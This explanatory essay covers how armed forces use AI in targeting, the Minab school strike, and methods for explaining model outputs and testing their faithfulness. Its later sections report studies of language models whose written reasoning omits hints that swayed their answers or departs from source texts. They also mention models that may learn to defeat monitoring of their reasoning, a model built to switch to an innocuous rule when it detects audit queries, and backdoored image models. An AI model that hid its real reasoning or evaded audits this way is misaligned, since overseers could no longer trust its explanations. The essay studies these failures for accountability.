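# Explaining the Decisions of Military AI When Lives Are at Stake

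## How armed forces use AI and what it means to explain a decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for targets, warn of attack, plan operations, and defend or break into computer networks. Most of the newer software relies on machine learning. Engineers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large number of examples, instead of writing out rules. Such a model may be right most of the time even though its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how an input led to an output. People usually call such a system a black box.

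The problem is most serious when the output helps decide whom to kill. Someone who demands an explanation after a strike may want an account of what the model computed, a record of how the whole decision was made, or a person who must answer for it. Institutions have worked on all three. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI, the Pentagon and NATO have adopted principles that include traceability, and the people who plan and approve attacks have duties under the law of armed conflict.

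### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Militaries treat an attack as the product of a targeting cycle, which runs from gathering intelligence to assessing what a strike achieved. Doctrines divide this cycle differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces find the target and strike it; and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap and loop back, so a decision to use force may take shape long before anyone fires. At the time, they thought AI support for setting goals was still mostly an aspiration, but they found systems in use or close to use in the other three phases.

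The software does several different jobs. The most familiar is image recognition, for which developers train a model on labelled pictures until it can label new ones ("tank", "building"), usually with a score for how strongly the picture fits the label. Data fusion combines many feeds into a single view of an area. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, gives the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts.

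Other software ranks targets. According to Wood and colleagues, the Israeli military's Lavender gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and bridges. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve an attack.

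Finally, language models translate, summarise and draft text. The company Primer markets a tool that extracts Russian speech from intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it in bullet points. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American startup that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target.

These jobs are linked, with each model's output becoming evidence for the next. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by campaigners critical of military AI, illustrates this with an invented case. A language model translates a text message as containing the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. Software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. A scoring model gives him seven out of ten, the threshold for being classed as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. Anyone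 who wants to explain the final recommendation has to explain the translation, the match and the score as well.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines all of these jobs in one interface. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the platform now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. It also reports that Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told Al-Monitor (2026) that Maven is "essentially an overlay". In a demonstration that Al-Monitor describes, a Pentagon official turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow in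 which the software weighed the available assets and presented a commander with options.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users, though the figure rests partly on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US combatant command uses it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also begun running logistics, readiness and budget data through it. Janes reported that NATO bought a version in March 2025.

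US and Israeli forces used Maven extensively in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) counts more than 1,000 targets struck with its help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. One of the first-day targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where two American missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in that process. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that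 work in several minutes.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command responsible for the region, has also said that humans kept the final say. Nothing on the public record directly contradicts them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

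### Decision support and autonomous weapons

By that description, Maven is an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

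Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by the consequences of an error. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

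An analyst using a decision-support system has at least a brief moment when she could read an explanation and change her mind. With an autonomous weapon, the person in charge can learn beforehand how the weapon generally behaves, and investigators can ask afterwards what it did, but nobody has to read an explanation while it is operating.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is not sharp, though. The same American Patriot air-defence hardware can run in a manual mode, in which an operator decides to engage, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software directly to fire control. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that speed, together with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it), can reduce the human to a passive approver. A decision-support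 system then works as an autonomous weapon in practice.

Wood and colleagues go further and object to treating "AI" as a single thing to be for or against, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Facial recognition raises concerns about ethnic bias based on people's appearance. Primer's audio tool raises hardly any of those concerns, but it might flag a harmless local idiom as suspicious. The concern with South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile is reliability. Its maker advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of film.

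Military AI systems also vary in how explainable they are, even within one company's products. MetaConstellation can send alerts when conditions set by its users are met, and anyone can read such a rule. But models that learn tactics by playing millions of simulated battles may choose moves that no one can explain.

This advice is sound but incomplete. A commander looking at Maven sees a recommendation, not the components that produced it, and somebody has to judge the system as a whole. Wood and colleagues also concede that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake with the same degree of inaccuracy. The significance of the output differs, and it depends on the use as much as on the technology.

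### Three sources of opacity

A system can be opaque for different reasons, and the remedy for one may not help with another. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of technical knowledge, and by a mismatch between how a model works and how people reason.

Secrecy is the simplest barrier to explanation. Someone understands the system, or could, but will not tell. This is common in military AI. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues can say little more about Titan, a Palantir targeting truck that the US Army has already received, than that it contains AI and is used for targeting. Disclosing the information, or giving the person asking a security clearance, would solve this problem.

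Users who lack technical knowledge may not understand a system even when they have its manual. According to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies. The remedy is training, which has had to catch up with the software. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for Maven trainers on 23–27 February 2026, ending the day before the war began.

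The mismatch remains even when everyone involved has security clearance and technical expertise. An image model may contain millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "wheel" or "launch tube". Its output depends on all of them together, so reading the individual weights does not explain it. Wood and colleagues expect the problem to be acute with drone swarms, whose coordinated behaviour may be alien to human reasoning. Research on explainable AI mainly addresses this kind of opacity, though many complaints about black boxes are actually about secrecy.

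### A truck in an orchard

Writers on the subject use its main terms loosely, and many treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. A drone films a truck parked in an orchard, and a model labels the truck "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.91. An analyst confirms the label, a colonel approves a strike, and the truck turns out to have been carrying irrigation pipes.

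Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of why the model produced its output. Here the software might shade the pixels it rates as most important to the score, and the analyst would see that they show the row of tubes on the truck bed. The shading is faithful only if those pixels actually drove the output.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can read the model's workings without a separate explanation. Suppose the software instead used a short rule, flagging any vehicle that is longer than eight metres and has at least six parallel tubes and a warm engine. Anyone could check the truck against this rule and see that the rule would also flag a truck carrying pipes.

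Transparency concerns what outsiders can find out about the system in general, including its purpose, its training data and its test results. A transparent maker would have disclosed that the training pictures contained almost no farm vehicles.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision from records of its data, software, outputs and human actions. For the truck, that means recording the video frame, the model version, the score, the time the analyst clicked "confirm", and what the colonel had in front of him when he approved.

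Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to answer for the decision and bear its consequences. The colonel has this duty, and perhaps so does the analyst or the ministry that bought the software, but the model never does.

Each of these can exist without the others. The shaded image makes the output explainable even though nobody can read the underlying model. The short rule is perfectly interpretable, but it is not transparent at all if the army classifies it. Published test results show how often the model errs, but not why it was wrong about this truck. The log may be complete to the second without explaining the 0.91, or the analyst may have had an excellent explanation on her screen that the system never saved. A court martial can hold the colonel to account for approving a strike based on a black-box system's output. An army can also have the shading, the rule, the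 test results and the log without punishing or compensating anyone or admitting anything.

### Who asks for an explanation

Which of these things matters depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | When | What they need to know about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Minutes or seconds before confirming the label | What in the picture produced the label, how often the model errs on similar scenes, what other evidence there is |
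| Commander | Before approving the strike | How sure the staff are, how much of the case rests on software alone, what happens if the label is wrong |
| Military lawyer | Before the strike, and ideally before the army buys the system | Whether the evidence justifies treating the truck as a military target, and which civilians are nearby |
| Investigator | Weeks or months later | The exact sequence of data, outputs and human actions, and the points where someone could have caught the error |
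| Legislator | When voting on money or rules, and after a disaster | Whether this was a single mistake or a pattern, and who has the job of fixing it |
| Victim's family | Afterwards, sometimes for years | Why their relative died, in plain words, and whether anyone accepts responsibility |
| Adversary | During a crisis or a war | Whether the strike was deliberate or a mistake |

An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. The shaded image might help an analyst who has three minutes, but it is of little use to a grieving family. An investigator wants the full log, which no commander could read in time.

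Several of these people have asked about Minab. The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March 2026, and Cooper promised members of Congress transparency in May. The Pentagon had still not released its report when officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. United Nations investigators separately concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

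Some of the reluctance to publish may have a military reason. An enemy who learns that the score depends largely on a row of parallel tubes can cover the tubes on his real launchers or lay pipes on trucks as decoys. The family of the man in the orchard would need some of the same information to understand why he died.

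## How models are explained and how far the explanations can be believed

The shaded picture of the truck in the orchard is a local explanation, meaning it covers a single output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. Most of the methods below are added to a black-box model. They produce an explanation separate from the model's output, and that explanation can be wrong even when the output is right.

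### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. For an image, the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

The basic method measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A small change in x₁ changes the result by w₁ times that amount, and a small change in x₂ changes it by w₂ times that amount, so the explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂). In a deep network these sensitivities vary from picture to picture, and the software calculates them by working backwards from the score through the network's layers.

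A pixel can be important to a network's decision even when the score is barely sensitive to it. If the network's score for "launcher" is already near the maximum, changing any one pixel of the tubes may hardly move it, even though the tubes are the reason for the score. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the sensitivities along a path from a blank picture to the real one. But even a perfect saliency map would show only where the evidence was. Bright pixels over the truck bed could mean that the network responded to the tubes, their spacing or their shadow.

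LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to a model's internal workings, which is useful when a supplier keeps them secret. The software divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the patches left visible, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation is the weight given to each patch. However, the weighted sum only approximates the model for images similar to the original, and a different random set of copies can produce different weights.

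Shapley values come from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP, a widely used method, applies the idea to models by treating the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff.

Suppose a model scores a vehicle as a possible rocket launcher from three pieces of evidence: its shape, its heat, and a record of launcher activity at its location. With no evidence the score is 0.10. Shape alone gives 0.30, heat alone 0.20 and location alone 0.50. Shape and heat together give 0.45, shape and location 0.75, and heat and location 0.60. With all three, the score is 0.90 and the software flags the vehicle.

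How much each piece of evidence adds depends on which pieces the model already has. Location adds 0.40 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.50) and 0.45 if it comes last (from 0.45 to 0.90). Shapley's solution is to add the evidence in every possible order and average each piece's contributions.

| Order in which the evidence arrives | Shape adds | Heat adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, heat, location | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
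| Shape, location, heat | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Heat, shape, location | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Heat, location, shape | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Location, shape, heat | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Location, heat, shape | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

The three averages sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Location accounts for more than half of that rise. An analyst can see from this that the case rests mostly on a database entry and that the sensors alone would have produced a score of only 0.45.

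But the explanation can't reveal outdated intelligence, which became an issue after the Minab strike. Location would get the same 0.425 whether someone recorded it that morning or ten years ago, because the calculation only measures how the model used the value it received.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a missing location with some value, such as an average, and the value chosen affects the shares. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for twenty, so real software estimates the averages from a sample.

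### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Suppose the software flags any vehicle that scores 0.70 or more. Without the location record, the vehicle would have scored 0.45 and not been flagged. With a cold engine, it would have scored 0.75 and still been flagged. Many people find this easier to use than a list of shares because it shows the analyst what to check.

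However, several counterfactuals can be true at once. Removing the shape also lowers the score below the threshold, to 0.60. The analyst would check the database after seeing one explanation and the video after seeing the other, and whoever designed the software decided which one she sees. With image models, the smallest change that flips the label is often a pattern of noise too faint for people to see, so designers have to restrict the search to changes that could happen in the world, such as an empty truck bed.

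### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Researchers test attributions indirectly because they have no independent record of what drove the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review, describes several tests. One, called comprehensiveness, removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Another, called sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score is lost. For the flagged vehicle, removing location lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, while keeping only location lowers it to 0.50. A third test checks whether the shares sum to the change in the score. The review notes that Shapley values pass this test by construction, so passing it is not evidence in their favor.

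The tests can contradict each other. For example, a model might flag any vehicle that has a launch tube or a radar mast. If a vehicle has both, an explanation that names only the tube scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the tube alone keeps the model's score high. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the mast keeps the model's score high when the tube is removed. A supplier can therefore make the same explanation look excellent or worthless by choosing which result to report. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem.

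Blacking out part of a picture, such as a truck bed, may lower the network's score simply because the network was not trained on trucks with black rectangles on them. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 by retraining the network on the altered pictures. In one experiment they blanked 90% of the pixels at random, and the retrained network still classified about 64% of the pictures correctly, compared with 77% when nothing was removed. Blanking the pixels an attribution method picks as most important should lower accuracy more than blanking random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, recounts that several methods did about as well as random choice.

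In the best-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network ought to change a lot. In a companion test, researchers train a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compare the two networks' maps. With some popular methods, the maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among these methods.

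Their maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an ordinary edge detector also produces a coherent-looking picture that has nothing to do with the model's decision. A method that traces outlines would clearly highlight the tubes on the truck whether or not the network had learned to recognize a launcher.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that saliency methods that leave the network's sensitivities unmodified do respond to randomised weights, and so pass this sanity check. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, as it should for a faithful method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes some of the reported failures. Its experiments used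 pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted the correct object, so the result depends partly on the task. Failing a sanity check is a reason to distrust a method on that kind of picture, but passing shows only that the map has some connection to the network's weights.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two teams that changed saliency maps by altering pictures in ways people can't see. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP query a model with altered data, which often look unlike any real record. They built a model that discriminated by race on real records but switched to an innocuous rule when it detected an altered one. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then largely reflected the innocuous rule. A dishonest supplier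 could use the same trick to pass a ministry's audit.

Despite these weaknesses, attribution and related experiments have exposed faults in military image recognition. MSTAR is a collection of radar pictures of military vehicles that DARPA and a US Air Force laboratory released in the late 1990s. Researchers still use it to test target recognition, and networks score very well on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews experiments that suggest these networks rely partly on the background. One team found that removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while masking the vehicle cut it to 27%. Another trained a network on the background alone and got more than 40% right. A third used Shapley values to estimate how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed.

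The fall to 33% may partly reflect the network's unfamiliarity with blank backgrounds. The accuracy of the network trained only on backgrounds is stronger evidence. It shows that the ground around a vehicle in these pictures indicates the vehicle's type, as it would if each type had been parked in its own field. An army that relied on the 98% figure would find the network less accurate once the vehicles moved.

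### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text the same way it generates the answer, one fragment at a time, and nothing in the process guarantees that the text mentions what determined the answer. A commander may still find it the most natural kind of explanation, because it reads like a memo from a staff officer.

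Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, did this with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases in which it had changed the answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

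Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers publish the weights. He used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

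How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and 35.5% of hints that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. A headquarters would produce the last two kinds of influence every day, for example when an officer mentions what the general thinks or pastes in the previous shift's assessment.

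Young also ran a cruder keyword search and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An interface that shows only the final answer would therefore hide most of the warnings in the reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. No human labelled the cases to establish which rate was right. A buyer could reasonably conclude that unacknowledged influence is common, but a ten-point difference between two models isn't enough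 evidence to choose one over the other.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A, and constructs a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it.

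*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied a related failure that matters for intelligence work, in which a model asked to report what a source text contains departs from it. When sources conflicted with what the models' training favoured, 65.1% of a Claude model's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation and led to an output that departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, in reasoning that discussed the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. An analyst who asks what an intercepted enemy message claims needs to know even if the claim is false, and a responsible-sounding paragraph about misinformation may keep her from noticing that the model hasn't reported the claim.

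*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. For example, if a vehicle was supposedly flagged for its shape, one can run the case again with the shape of an ordinary lorry. Models could also be trained to pass this test. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. Some models may also learn to defeat monitoring of their reasoning.

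Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, argue that a model's written reasoning may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's actual computation. An analyst who sees a ten-year-old map mentioned in the reasoning has something to check, though she learns much less if she sees nothing suspicious.

### Tracing a network's internal features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model computes internally. This is difficult because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity as a set of features. There are many more features than units, but only a few are active at once. Researchers label a feature, for example "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it. They then turn the feature up or down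 in the model and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied a method of this kind to a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas that were active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

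The same work found that the model described its own arithmetic incorrectly. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

This kind of analysis is far from ready for an analyst who has only three minutes. The researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took a few hours of human effort. They also traced a substitute that approximates the original model, so these explanations, too, may not be faithful to the original.

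Shortcuts that need less computation have done poorly so far. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could pick out the internal features that matter by altering 116 features inside a language model and comparing the effects with SHAP's estimates. The correlation for how much each feature mattered was 0.256 using a linear model and 0.279 using a small neural network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for whether a feature pushed the output up or down was near zero using the linear model. The linear model's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

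### What DARPA's programme set out to do and found

Much of the early work on these methods came from a military research programme. DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, and the programme's manager presented it to prospective bidders the next day. The slides (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*) list the programme's main strands as explainable models, the interface that presents an explanation, and the psychology of explanation. The programme was aimed at people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

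Research in DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017 and ran for four years. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA encouraged the developers to modify deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, to build models that people could read, or to infer a simpler model of a black box by experimenting on it, as LIME does.

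The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Its plan called for people to do a task with a system that gave explanations, with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a conventional system that could not give any. Researchers would then measure how satisfied the users were, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

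About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's guidance and the rest on their own, often online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, a later manager of the programme, summarises the results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

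Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations are good. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that users in a survey will prefer almost any explanation to none. DARPA's comparison with partial explanations was a better test than a comparison with no explanation. But satisfaction and trust describe the user's reaction, so a clear, plausible explanation could score well on both even if it were false.

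Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, worked on software agents that learn by trial and error. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they report that many agents with high scores were extremely brittle and hard to explain. People also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how the software worked and often clung to them.

The programme also had successes. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helped people spot image models that an attacker had tampered with during training so that a hidden trigger would cause errors. As of September 2020, people using the tool did this better than the automated detectors alone. An army that buys models from outside suppliers may find this more useful than a heat map on every picture.

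### Whether readable models cost accuracy

DARPA designed its programme around a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha wrote that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, were often the least accurate. They illustrated this with a graph they called notional, which showed what they expected and was not based on measurements. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan of the US Military Academy suggests that belief in the trade-off helps explain why recent military policies on AI give less attention to explainability.

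The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the belief, at least as a general rule. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she begins by arguing that an add-on explanation that always matched the black box would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten.

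Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It can use more than 130 pieces of information. Using data from Florida, her group produced three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and spot if a clerk has typed the wrong number of offences, an error that may go unnoticed in a COMPAS score.

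She also gives a reason to expect this result elsewhere. For many problems, a large number of models fit the data almost equally well. If that set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can read. Finding it takes more work, and a company that profits from a secret formula has little reason to try.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. It is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples. This helps, but a person still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

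Tests on images suggest that making a model easier to understand can make it less accurate. In 2019 Brendel and Bethge built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for the conventional network it was based on. For some tasks, such as translating intercepted Russian speech, nobody has a short list of rules that works.

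DARPA's programme produced limited evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Turek reports on Guided Zoom, a technique that checks whether a network is using the same sort of evidence for a new picture as it did in training, and corrects the label if not. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Tools developed for explanation can therefore make a model more accurate, but the network remains as opaque as before, and these results don't show that a readable model could replace it.

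The trade-off therefore seems real for some jobs and mostly imaginary for others. Lavender's risk scores rest on the kind of data for which Rudin's argument is most convincing, so an army that wants a black box for that job should have to show that a readable score does worse. The case for a neural network is much stronger for recognising vehicles in video.

Many systems do both jobs, and engineers could make the second one readable even if the first is not. For the vehicle that scored 0.90, for example, if each piece of evidence is either present or absent, the model that combines the evidence consists entirely of the eight scores. An analyst could read them off a card without any Shapley values. She would still have to trust the network that judged the shape, and she wouldn't know how old the location record was unless the designers had made its date an input.

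## Whether explanations help the person who must decide

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still not help the analyst who reads it. Her task is to accept the software's correct outputs and reject the wrong ones, so for this purpose she understands the system to the extent that she can tell which outputs to accept. She needs to recognise that a truck carrying pipes is the sort of thing the network gets wrong, but she doesn't need to know how it arrived at a score of 0.91 for the truck in the orchard.

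An explanation can increase trust, the willingness to rely on the system, without improving understanding. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 labels, of which 90 are correct. These invented figures show her decisions with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels she accepts (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong labels she accepts (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
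| Right decisions in total (of 100) | 76 | 83 |

Without the explanation, she accepted 80% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. With it, she accepts 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. She makes more right decisions overall because most labels are correct, but she has become worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. She also accepts two more wrong labels, either of which could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. A study that measured only her trust, or only her total number of right decisions, would count the explanation as a success.

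### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. A user makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice from the machine, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An error of omission may have occurred before the Minab strike, when staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to the crews' practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

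The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Teaching people simply to distrust software would therefore replace fatal errors of overtrust with fatal errors like this one.

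Making the software more accurate doesn't remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Presumably people stop looking for mistakes when they almost never find any.

### Experiments on advice about targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would defer to a robot in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and a symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether the symbol had marked enemies or allies. The robot gave its opinion, the participant could change her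 answer, and she then decided whether to fire a missile.

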